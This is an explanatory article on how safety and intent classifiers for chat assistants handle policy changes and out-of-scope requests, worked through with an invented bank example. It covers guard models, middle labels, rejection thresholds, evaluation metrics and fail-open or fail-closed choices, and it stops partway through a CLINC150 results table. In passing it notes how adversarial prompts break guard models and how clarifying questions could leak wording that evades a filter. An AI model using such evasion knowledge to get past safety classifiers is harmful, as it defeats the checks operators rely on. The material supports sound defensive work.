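# Safety classifiers under changing rules and unknown requests: how they fail, and how to build and check a rejection option

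## What safety and intent classifiers decide, and what changes under them

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is allowed. Companies use these models to screen the requests to chat assistants, the assistants' answers, or both, much as spam filters screen email. An intent classifier assigns each request to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as "check balance" or "block a card", and the assistant then runs the routine for that purpose. If the assistant acts only on requests that match a purpose, the intent classifier also decides which requests are allowed, so it is a safety classifier too.

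Safety and intent classifiers both learn from examples that people have labelled, and both choose their output from a label set, the list of categories or intents that the builders fixed before training. When an organisation rewrites its rules, the correct label for a request can change. Customers may also ask for something that no label describes. A classifier can do very well on its own test set and still fail in both cases.

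### From text to a decision

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the arithmetic with a film review that a classifier must label positive or negative. The program turns the text into numbers called features, such as the count of positive words (three), the count of negative words (two), and whether the word "no" appears (it does). It multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training, then adds the products and a constant to get the logit, which is 0.833 for this review. The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts any logit $z$ to a number between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.70, the estimated probability that the review is positive. Newer classifiers use features learned by a neural network instead of word counts, but the last step is much the same.

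With more than two labels, the classifier computes one logit per label, and a function called softmax turns the whole list into probabilities. Label $k$ out of $K$ gets

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. In a six-label example from the same textbook, the logits are 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1. Their exponentials add up to about 33.2. The fifth label's exponential is 24.5, so its probability is 24.5/33.2, or 0.74. The other labels get, in order, 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10 and 0.01.

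Subtracting 5 from all six logits, as if the evidence for every label had become much weaker, shrinks each exponential by the same factor. The factor cancels, and the fifth label still gets 0.74. Softmax only compares the labels with one another, so its output doesn't show whether any of them fits. This is partly why it can give a label a high score on an unfamiliar request.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The usual threshold for two labels is 0.5, but this is only a convention, and a builder who worries more about missing harm than about blocking harmless requests can set it lower. In the six-label example, the top label's probability is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the system would act on that label with a threshold of 0.7 but would need another way to handle the request with a threshold of 0.8.

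### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest of the three kinds in use is the fixed-label moderation classifier. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built, with eight categories such as hateful content, violence and self-harm. Each category has its own small output network and its own score, instead of sharing a softmax with the others, so a message can count as both hateful and violent, or score low in all eight. OpenAI's current moderation service uses the same design, with 13 categories, a score between 0 and 1 for each, and an overall flag.

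Such a classifier never receives the written policy as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns a boundary from what the examples on each side have in common. The classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. A developer can move the cut-off for a category, say to block more borderline violence, but this does not change the definition of violence that the classifier learned. Markov and colleagues give the example of "I will kill you", which their labels treat as violence but a fiction site might well want to permit.

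A guard model is a language model that works as a safety classifier, and many guard models take the policy as text along with each request. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta built an early one, Llama Guard, from a language model with seven billion parameters and a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its prompt contains a numbered list of harm categories with guidelines for each, the conversation to judge, and an instruction on the form of the answer. The categories are the classifier's classes, and the guidelines define what is acceptable within each class and what is not. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories.

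A language model can still provide a harm score. It produces each word by computing probabilities over its whole vocabulary, again with a softmax, so the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word of its answer can serve as the score. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a model page for a later version, describes this step and the threshold that follows it.

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to take account of the list of categories by editing its training data in two ways. In some examples, they deleted categories that the content did not violate and kept the verdict. In others, they deleted every category that the content did violate and changed the verdict to "safe". These edits prepare the model well for rules that are added or removed whole. Neither produces examples in which a category stays on the list but its wording changes, though policies are often reworded.

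OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes further in the same direction by taking any policy the developer writes and reasoning through it step by step before giving a verdict. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform it, and that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. Internally, the company first runs small, fast classifiers to find the content worth the slower check. Putting a policy in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow it. *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) found that several widely used guard models performed markedly worse on policies absent from their training.

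The third kind, the intent classifier, sorts requests by purpose rather than harm. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, from bank transfers to jokes, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests that belong to none of them. Users send ordinary out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom", because they do not know exactly what an assistant can do. The best in-scope accuracy was about 96%, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope requests. Those models are long out of date, but Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, still call detecting such requests a key challenge. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) considers handling them well essential in banking, among other fields.

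### A running example

The bank in this example and all its figures are invented. It offers customers a chat assistant with an intent classifier for ten purposes: check balance, transfer money, pay a bill, block a card, order a card, dispute a charge, change address, find a branch, ask about loan rates and open a savings account. A guard model checks every request against a policy with twelve general harm categories, including violent crime, financial crime, self-harm and specialised advice. The assistant receives 10,000 requests a day. Of these, 400 (4%) are out of scope for the intent classifier and 9,600 are in scope.

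### When the rule changes and the request does not

*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) writes moderation as a function $f_p(x)$, which equals 1 if content $x$ is harmful under policy $p$ and 0 otherwise. The right answer for the same $x$ may therefore change when the policy does. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) likewise note that the same action by an AI agent can be acceptable under one policy and violate another.

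A real rule shows how easily this happens. The default policy text for Llama Guard 4, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, has 14 categories, and the sixth forbids content with specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Few banks could live with that as it stands. Suppose the invented bank starts from this rule and then makes four changes to its policy over a year:

- It narrows the advice rule to permit comparisons among its own products. "Which of your savings accounts suits me best for £5,000?" goes from forbidden to allowed.
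- It widens the rule to cover comparisons with competitors' prices. "Is your loan cheaper than the one next door?" goes from allowed to forbidden.
- It removes an old ban on talk about cryptocurrency, and "Can I pay a crypto exchange from my account?" becomes allowed.
- It adds a rule against revealing internal security checks, and "Above what amount do your staff check a transfer by hand?" becomes forbidden.

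A policy-flip pair is the same content judged under two policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it. Each of these requests forms such a pair under the old and new policies. A classifier that still applies last year's rules gets all four wrong. After a removal or a narrowing, it blocks customers who have done nothing wrong, and they complain. After an addition or a widening, it lets through what the bank has just decided to stop, and quite possibly nobody notices. Inspecting the requests alone would not reveal either error, because only the policy has changed.

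### Forbidden and unknown are different questions

In the other failure, the rules stay the same, but a request arrives that no label fits. The table shows why such a request should not be treated as a kind of harm or as a weak form of "unsafe". A request counts as known here if it fits at least one label in either of the bank's two lists, the ten intents or the twelve harm categories. The table uses the policy in force before the rule on security checks.

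| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | "How much is in my current account?" (intent: check balance) | "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" |
| **Harmful** | "How do I split cash deposits so that nobody asks where the money came from?" (category: financial crime) | "Above what amount do your staff check a transfer by hand?" |

The question about manual checks is harmful because a thief who learns the answer can keep each transfer just below the limit. Liu and colleagues say that financial firms must police the disclosure of confidential information, which general-purpose policies tend not to cover.

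A guard model that can output only "safe" or "unsafe" has no suitable output for the requests in the right-hand column. It outputs "safe" whenever no listed category applies, so it will tend to pass both requests, which is correct for the weather and wrong for the transfer limit. The separate scores of a moderation classifier have the same weakness, since 13 low scores can mean either harmless content or a harm missing from the list. The intent classifier errs differently. Its softmax must divide the full probability among ten purposes, so it may well label the transfer question "transfer money". None of these outputs distinguishes a request that was checked and found acceptable from one that the list doesn't cover.

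New rules also move the boundary. Once the bank adds its rule on security checks, the request in the lower right of the table becomes forbidden and known. Organisations therefore learn which rule to write next partly from requests that fit no label.

### Measuring a classifier on the example

Suppose the bank now gives its intent classifier an unknown output. For each request the classifier computes a rejection score, higher when the request looks more out of scope, and it marks as unknown everything above a threshold. One day's results might look like this:

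| | Marked unknown | Given an intent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| In scope | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |

The 480 are false rejections and the 100 are false acceptances. Precision is the share of rejections that were correct, 300 out of 780, or 38%. Recall is the share of out-of-scope requests that the classifier caught, 300 out of 400, or 75%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.51.

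Accuracy is a poor guide here because out-of-scope requests are rare. The classifier correctly judges whether a request is in scope for 9,420 of the 10,000 requests, or 94.2%, but a classifier that never rejected anything would score 96%. Harmful text is also rare. Markov and colleagues found that only 3.4% of randomly sampled production texts deserved any undesired label, so they dropped accuracy as a check on their annotators.

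Precision and recall for a guard model usually treat "unsafe" as the positive class. On Aegis 2.0, a test set with 1,960 items and twelve harm categories, Liu and colleagues measured a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.66 for Llama Guard 3 8B. This means that 93% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, but it missed about a third of the unsafe prompts. The general-purpose model that they paired with it had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.90. Which model is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. For intent classifiers, Larson and colleagues put more weight on recall because a false acceptance gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts another try, though the bank's 480 customers a day might mind that more.

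Precision also depends heavily on how common out-of-scope requests are. Suppose the same classifier, with 75% recall and 5% of in-scope requests rejected, is tested on 5,000 out-of-scope and 5,000 in-scope requests. It correctly rejects 3,750 out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 250 in-scope ones, so its precision rises from 38% to 94%. A builder who sees 94% in a test report will get much lower precision in production if out-of-scope requests are much rarer there.

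AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this dependence and does not require a threshold. It is the chance that a random out-of-scope request gets a higher rejection score than a random in-scope one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three out-of-scope requests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in-scope requests score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which makes twelve pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all four in-scope scores, the 0.6 is higher than three and the 0.3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. The bank's daily traffic contains 400 × 9,600 = 3.84 million such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.91 would mean that about 3.5 million of them are in the right order. That is a fair summary of the score, but it doesn't show how many customers a usable threshold would turn away.

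FPR@95 is the share of in-scope requests that the classifier rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, a demanding setting that here means catching 380 of the 400. If the classifier also rejects 2,880 of the 9,600 in-scope requests, FPR@95 is 30%, and only 380 of the day's 3,260 rejections, or 12%, are correct. Some papers swap the two roles by fixing the threshold so that 95% of in-scope requests pass and reporting the share of out-of-scope requests that also pass. The first threshold, with its 480 false rejections, is exactly that setting, and it lets through 100 of the 400 out-of-scope requests, or 25%. The same scores on the same day therefore give an "FPR@95" of 30% under one definition and 25% under the other.

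## Deciding what counts as unknown and what the classifier then does

Before choosing a method for detecting unknown requests, a builder has to write down which requests are in scope and which outputs the classifier may give. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, began with this step when they built an off-topic filter for chat assistants at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They call a request off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope in the system prompt, the developer's text telling a language model what its job is. They also looked for difficult cases, such as very short or vague requests, requests in several languages and deliberate attempts to get around the scope.

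Builders classify similar requests differently. Chua and colleagues treat a request for Python code as off-topic for a healthcare chatbot. *Fence* (2026), on small guardrail models for particular applications, suggests that trying to get code out of a banking chatbot may count as prompt injection, an attempt to override the model's instructions. Either choice is reasonable, but the first leads to a polite refusal and the second perhaps to a security alert, so the written scope has to specify which category applies.

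The invented bank has to define its ten purposes, because their names alone leave some requests unclear. "Order a card" might include a gift card, and "ask about loan rates" might include "Would I get a loan?" OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises policy writers to define the key terms, state what falls on each side of the line, and add four to six short examples close to it. The same advice works for a scope. The bank also has to decide what to do with mixed requests, such as "What's my balance, and will it rain tomorrow?" Writing down a scope doesn't help much if the scope is "chat about anything", because, as Chua and colleagues point out, "off-topic" then means very little.

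### Three meanings of "unknown"

A classifier may be unable to place a request for three quite different reasons:

- No category fits. "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" matches none of the bank's purposes, and no improvement to the model would change that. The bank can decline, or add a category if many customers ask.
- The rules are ambiguous. Under the bank's new advice rule, "Are your loan rates any good?" could be asking for a permitted comparison among its own products or a forbidden one with competitors. Two careful employees might disagree, and somebody has to clarify the rule.
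- The model is unsure. Any employee would understand "my card's gone walkabout", but a classifier trained on plainer wording may split its probability between blocking a card and ordering one. More training examples, a stronger model or a question to the customer would help.

With a single "unknown" output, the bank can't tell which of these remedies it needs. The same problem affects moderation datasets that put a middle label between "safe" and "unsafe".

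### Middle labels in moderation

*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which 12 annotators labelled about 26,000 prompts and conversations. Besides "Safe" and a list of harm categories, the annotators could choose "Other" or "Needs Caution". "Other" means that the content is harmful but fits no listed category, and annotators who choose it write down the kind of harm.

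"Needs Caution" is less clear. Annotators were told to use it when they were unsure whether a text was toxic or had too little context to judge. The definition in the guard model's prompt also included text that is toxic or immoral in general. The label therefore covers annotator doubt, missing information and a vague kind of harm. It is also common, with 3,461 annotations compared with 132 for "Other" and 10,085 for "Safe".

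The rare label was useful. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) sorted the free-text descriptions into nine further categories, including fraud, malware and unauthorised advice. Removing these nine from a guard model's prompt lowered its average F1 on four tests from 0.803 to 0.787, although F1 rose on one of them.

For "Needs Caution", the 2024 study trained two versions of Llama Guard, one that counted the label as unsafe and one that counted it as safe. Their F1 scores were:

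| "Needs Caution" counted as | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat | Aegis's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Safe | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Neither version does better on every test. Part of the stricter version's lead on the last test may also come from the scoring, since *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (2024) reports that evaluations always count Aegis's ambiguous samples as unsafe. The area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, differs between the two versions by at most 0.004 on any test. They rank content almost equally well, so treating the middle label differently seems mostly to have moved the cut-off.

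The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, defines its middle label, "controversial", as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which application is judging it. This is the second meaning, an ambiguous or disputed rule. But the team had few examples of such content, so it produced the label in another way:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half it trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one was strict and the other lenient.
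3. It ran each pair of models on the half that they had not seen.
4. It marked as controversial the items on which the strict and lenient models disagreed.

An item gets the label if its verdict changes with the mix of training data, which means it lies close to the models' decision boundary. Reasonable policies may well classify such an item differently. But the item may also just be oddly worded, in which case the label has the third meaning, model uncertainty.

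Qwen3Guard can run in a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The largest model's F1 score on Aegis prompts is 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, while on ToxicChat it is 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The Qwen3Guard report's average of 90.0 over seven English prompt tests uses the better mode for each test. An operator who uses one mode throughout would get about 86 with either, slightly below the 87.0 of a competing model, PolyGuard.

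Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, reject the middle label. They argue that it lumps all uncertain cases together, so an operator must accept or reject them as a whole, and that it adds to the cost of human review. Their own guard model instead lets the operator set a threshold on the probability of "unsafe". They are promoting a rival product, but the Aegis results partly support them, because the label there also acted much like a threshold. However, an operator can't tell why the model is unsure from a probability of 0.5 any better than from the label "controversial".

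Another guard model from Alibaba, *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), separates the risk in a text from the decision to block it. The model outputs a risk category and a confidence score, with an explanation on request, and the operator's policy determines what to block. Its developers merged many datasets and relabelled them under one standard, which flipped some verdicts. They removed some of these items, about 10% of the data. This makes the training data more consistent, but it also discards examples on which policies disagree, which a builder would need to teach a model the second meaning.

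### Five ways to produce an unknown output, or do without one

The simplest intent classifier has no unknown output, so every request gets one of the ten labels. On the day described earlier, the bank would wrongly reject none of its in-scope requests instead of 480, but it would give an intent to all 400 out-of-scope requests instead of 100 of them. This is acceptable if the assistant asks "Do you want to transfer money?" before doing anything, because the customer can then dismiss a wrong label with one tap. It is a poor choice if the assistant starts the routine at once.

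Setting a threshold on a score that the classifier already produces, such as its top probability, is almost as simple. The bank needs no out-of-scope examples and no retraining, and it can move the threshold in an afternoon. But the score was not trained to detect out-of-scope requests. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a top-probability score from an unmodified Llama 2 model. Its AUROC was 0.89 and 0.91 on two tests built from banking and travel requests. When all the requests came from banking customers, with 38 intents in scope and 39 out of scope, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The bank should worry most about out-of-scope requests like these, which resemble the ones in scope.

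A builder can also add an eleventh label, "other", and train it on out-of-scope examples. The softmax can then assign an unfamiliar request to that label, and the bank still runs only one model. Collecting the examples is difficult because out-of-scope requests have no subject in common, and the model learns only the kinds that somebody thought of. Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024), in *CantTalkAboutThis*, had language models write off-topic messages for 1,080 dialogues and found the messages rather simple. In one, a customer who has just booked a flight asks how to get a pilot's licence. When two experts wrote off-topic messages for 20 banking dialogues, every model did worse on them than on the generated messages, including the models trained on generated messages. The "other" examples also go out of date when the bank's purposes change. If the bank adds travel insurance, any questions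 about it among those examples become mislabelled.

A separate gate decides whether a request is in scope before it reaches the intent classifier. The bank can update the gate without changing the classifier, and the gate can stop unsupported requests before a large model processes them. However, the gate is a second model that makes its own errors. An unsupported request that the gate misses still gets an ordinary label unless the classifier also has an unknown output.

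Li and colleagues built such a gate by training a small linear model on the internal activations of a language model. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 on the difficult banking test. Comparing this with the top-probability score's 0.47 is not quite fair, because only the gate was trained on out-of-scope examples. Li and colleagues don't name a separate source of those examples for this test, so the gate may have been trained on the same 39 intents it had to reject.

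Chua and colleagues built a gate that takes the written scope as input, so one gate can serve many assistants. They used GPT-4o to generate pairs of a scope and a request, with half the requests off-topic, and trained two small models on them. The cross-encoder reads the scope and the request together, while the bi-encoder turns each into numbers separately and then compares them. The alternatives included a similarity threshold, a comparison with six stored examples, and a language model given only instructions.

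In this fifth design, the builder tells a language model that it may answer "none of these", or that it should refuse anything outside its job. The design requires no training, and anyone who can write can edit the scope. The table gives the precision and recall that Chua and colleagues measured on 17,201 generated pairs. Its last two columns assume that half of the test pairs were off-topic and apply the resulting error rates to the bank's 9,600 in-scope and 400 out-of-scope requests a day.

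| Method | Precision | Recall | False rejections a day | False acceptances a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | about 100 | 4 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | about 90 | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 0.95 | 0.99 | about 500 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 0.94 | 0.97 | about 590 | 12 |
| Six stored examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | about 390 | 148 |
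| Similarity threshold | 0.97 | 0.42 | about 120 | 232 |

At the bank, a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.99 would mean wrongly turning away about five times as many customers. The trained models had an advantage on this test because their training data came from the same generator. On three collections of harmful prompts, each paired with a random scope, the cross-encoder's recall fell to between 0.74 and 0.83, while the bi-encoder's was between 0.86 and 0.99.

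Instructions alone worked less well in longer conversations. Sreedhar and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo rejected 74% of the generated off-topic messages in banking dialogues, while a 43-billion-parameter NVIDIA model rejected 23%. After training on dialogues from other subjects, the NVIDIA model rejected 99%. These models are old, and current ones may stay within a set scope much better.

Training a model to keep to a written scope may also help it apply new harm rules. Ghosh and colleagues added the off-topic dialogues to a guard model's training data, and its F1 rose on all four harm categories missing from its training policy. F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for financial advice and from 0.90 to 0.94 for medical advice. These gains are modest, and the test prompts were synthetic.

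### Certifying the answers instead of the requests

All of these designs can miss a cleverly worded request. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, therefore limit the probability of each forbidden answer, whatever the user types. A system is certified at level $\epsilon$ if, for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ in a forbidden set, the probability of giving $y$ in response to $x$ is at most $\epsilon$.

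Their method uses two language models. The main model $L$ writes the answers. The guide model $G$ is small, has learned only from text within the domain, and never sees the user's prompt. The system works as follows:

1. $L$ writes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The system computes how probable the answer is under each model, and accepts it if $\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$, where $k$ is a limit that the builder sets.
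3. If the answer fails, $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times. After that the system returns "Abstained".

The probability of any answer $y$ is then at most $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$. The prompt does not appear in this formula, so no attack on the prompt can raise the limit.

Suppose $L$ gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. If $G$ gives each token of an answer about banking 0.05, the ratio per token is 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1. If $G$ gives each token of an answer about tax fraud 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the logarithm is 3.3. With $k = 2$, the system accepts the first answer and rejects the second. If the tax-fraud answer has 20 tokens and the system allows five tries, the limit is $2^{40} \times 5 \times 0.01^{20}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-28}$. Without the check, a clever enough prompt might push the probability of that answer close to 1.

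Each of these limits applies to only one exact wording, and a forbidden answer can be worded in countless ways, so the tiny numbers are less reassuring than they look. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all forbidden answers is impractical, so they test against a finite list. In their example, a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one listed answer a year needs an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. The invented bank handles 3.65 million requests a year, so for the same tolerance it would need an $\epsilon$ of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$. If its list held 1,000 answers and each could occur, it would need to divide that by 1,000.

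The method also does not identify unknown requests. "Yes, that's fine" is a normal sentence in banking, so the guide model would assign it a high probability even as a reply to a medical question. The bank could use certification as a last check on long written answers, but not as a replacement for the gate.

### What follows an unknown output

A refusal is the simplest response, and it suits requests that fit no category. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that a quick "Sorry, I can't respond" often makes an assistant less helpful. The bank rejects 480 in-scope requests by mistake each day, and a bare refusal doesn't tell those customers how to get help. A reply that lists the ten purposes helps them try again and takes almost no extra work.

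A clarifying question works best when the model's confidence is low or the user has left something out. One question, such as "Do you want to block your card or order a new one?", is enough to settle most of these cases. Asking is a bad idea when the request may be harmful, because the user can learn from the question which wording would get past the classifier.

When a rule is ambiguous, the request should go to a person, and OpenAI likewise advises policy writers to provide a route to manual review in such cases. The bank can't send every rejection to manual review, though. At three minutes each, its 780 daily rejections would take 39 hours of work, or about five full-time staff. Reviewers' decisions should also go to whoever maintains the policy, or the same questions will come up again.

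Chua and colleagues suggest running a fast gate on every request and a slower, more accurate one when the first is uncertain. The slower gate helps much less when the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous rule. It will apply one reading of the rule, perhaps quite consistently, but the bank has not agreed to that reading.

Sending a request to a weaker model makes sense if the danger comes from a very capable answer, as with advanced technical questions to a general assistant. The user still gets some help, so a mistake by the classifier does less harm than it would if the request were refused. Using a weaker model wouldn't protect the bank's transfer limits, since even a weak model can repeat a number it has access to.

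The last option is to allow the request and log it. This is reasonable when a wrong answer does little harm, but only if somebody reads the log. Aegis gained its nine extra categories because people later sorted the free-text notes.

### Failing open and failing closed

When the classifier has no usable verdict, a system that fails open lets the request through, and one that fails closed blocks it. Failing open is defensible when a mistake is small or easy to reverse, when another check follows, and when an attacker gains little by confusing the classifier. Failing closed is defensible when the action is hard to undo, such as a payment to a new account, or when the system's scope is so narrow that most blocked requests would be outside it anyway.

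The bank can combine the two. Its guard model can pass content that matches no harm category, because the intent classifier comes next and blocks whatever fits no purpose. The intent classifier then has a good chance of blocking the question about manual transfer checks, which no rule covered at first, as out of scope. A general-purpose assistant has no such second filter. If it failed closed on everything its harm policy did not mention, it would refuse harmless requests, such as questions about the weather.

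A system should fail closed when the classifier's output is malformed, even where it fails open on ordinary doubt. When Ghosh and colleagues attacked several guard models with adversarial prompts, most of the successful attacks made the model repeat a word or two, write nonsense or write nothing at all, rather than return a false "safe". A system that treats a missing verdict as permission would have let all of these through. Timeouts are harder to judge, because failing closed during an outage shuts down the whole service. In an outage, the bank might suspend transfers but keep the branch finder running.

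Failing closed can also hurt people. A customer whose card has just been stolen needs help within minutes, even if the classifier doesn't recognise the words they use to describe it. Customers should therefore be able to block a card with a button that doesn't depend on the classifier.

### An output specification for the bank

OpenAI's guide shows several output formats for a guard model. The fullest has a yes-or-no violation flag, the policy category, the numbers of the relevant rules, a confidence level and a short rationale. The bank's version adds a third verdict, the reason for it and the version of the policy. For "Are your loan rates any good?" the record would be:

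```json
{
  "policy_version": "2026-10",
  "intent": "ask_loan_rates",
  "rejection_score": 0.12,
  "verdict": "unknown",
  "reason": "rule_unclear",
  "rule_ids": ["advice-2", "advice-3"],
  "action": "send_to_staff"
}
```

The intent and the verdict are separate fields because a request's purpose can be clear even when the rule is in doubt, as in this example. The intent classifier outputs the intent and the rejection score, and the guard model outputs the verdict and the rule numbers. An ordinary program then looks up the action in a table, so the bank can change what happens to unknown requests without retraining either model.

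| Situation | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Known purpose, allowed | "How much is in my current account?" | Run the routine |
| Forbidden by a rule | "How do I split cash deposits so that nobody asks where the money came from?" | Refuse and log the rule number |
| Unknown: no label fits | "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" | List the ten purposes and log for weekly review |
| Unknown: rule unclear | "Are your loan rates any good?" | Send to staff, with a copy to the policy owner |
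| Unknown: model unsure | "My card's gone walkabout" | Ask which of the two likeliest purposes is right |
| No valid output | The guard model returns nonsense | Block and raise an alert |

The program uses simple tests to record why a request is unknown. A high rejection score means that no label fits, while a low rejection score with two intents nearly tied means that the model can't separate them. The guard model reports an unclear rule by listing the rules it can't decide between. These tests will sometimes be wrong, so each week staff should record their own reasons for a sample of unknown requests and compare them with the program's.

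The specification also needs an order of precedence for requests that match more than one row. A forbidden request stays forbidden even if its purpose is unclear, and invalid output from either model blocks the request whatever the other returns. If a request is only partly in scope, the assistant handles that part and declines the rest, but if any part is forbidden, it declines the whole request.

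## Testing a classifier on requests that fit none of its labels

An "unknown" output only helps if the classifier uses it, and classifiers often give an unfamiliar request an ordinary label with high confidence. Builders can measure how often this happens only by testing the classifier on requests it should reject. They can choose those requests based on what causes the misplaced confidence.

### Why the confidence is misplaced

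Softmax is part of the problem because it only compares the known labels with one another, and training makes this worse. The usual training loss for a request is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, so training keeps raising the correct label's score relative to the others. Unless the builder adds out-of-scope examples, the loss doesn't account for requests outside the list. The classifier therefore learns whatever cues separate the known labels, which can be very narrow. If only the "block a card" examples mention theft, the word "stolen" may be enough to trigger that label, even in "My bike was stolen, does my account include insurance?"

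Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, looked for such cues in RoBERTa, a small language model that builders often turn into a classifier. For pairs of intents that the model confused, they hid the five words that each pair shared most often. This left little more than "what day" and "my water" in a request about when to pay a water bill, yet the model labelled it "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Its confidence on out-of-scope banking requests was also higher after training on the full dataset than after training on five examples per intent.

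For some networks, confidence also grows with distance from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input.
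2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Beyond some value of $\alpha$, the point $\alpha x$ stays in the same region for good.
3. From there on, each logit changes along a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. The line with the steepest upward slope pulls ahead of the others without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the top probability approaches 1.

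If two labels have logits $0.5\alpha + 1$ and $0.3\alpha + 2$, the gap between them is $0.2\alpha - 1$. The first label's probability is then 0.5 at $\alpha = 5$, 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$, 0.993 at $\alpha = 30$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$. It rises with $\alpha$ even though the input resembles the first label no more closely than before.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two labels have exactly the same slopes. Dividing all the logits by a constant only moves the high confidence farther from the training data, and a threshold on the top probability cannot reject an input that scores 0.9999. A radial basis function network avoids the problem by computing its logits from the distances to its training examples. Far from all of them, it gives each of ten labels a probability of about 0.1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated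 Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class of a particular form also works, because far from the data that class outweighs the original ones.

However, the theorem needs inputs that can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have fixed limits. It also applies only loosely to text, since most language models contain steps that are not piecewise linear, and no sentence lies infinitely far from the others. In the banking tests by Zhang and colleagues, the requests closest in subject to the known intents received higher confidence than the distant ones. For a bank, softmax and the training loss are probably more important causes of overconfidence.

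### CLINC150

The dataset by Larson and colleagues, now usually called CLINC150, made out-of-scope requests a standard part of testing intent classifiers. Crowd workers wrote some of its out-of-scope requests by mistake, when they were trying to write a request for one of the 150 intents. They wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four requests per prompt. Only about 69% of the requests from these prompts were out of scope, so people who knew the intents well had to check them. The final dataset has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, of which 1,000 are in the test set.

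The table gives the results for BERT, the model with the best in-scope accuracy.

| Method | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Threshold on the top probability | 0 | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra label | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate gate, trained on fewer in-scope requests | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate gate, with Wikipedia sentences added | 15,000 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

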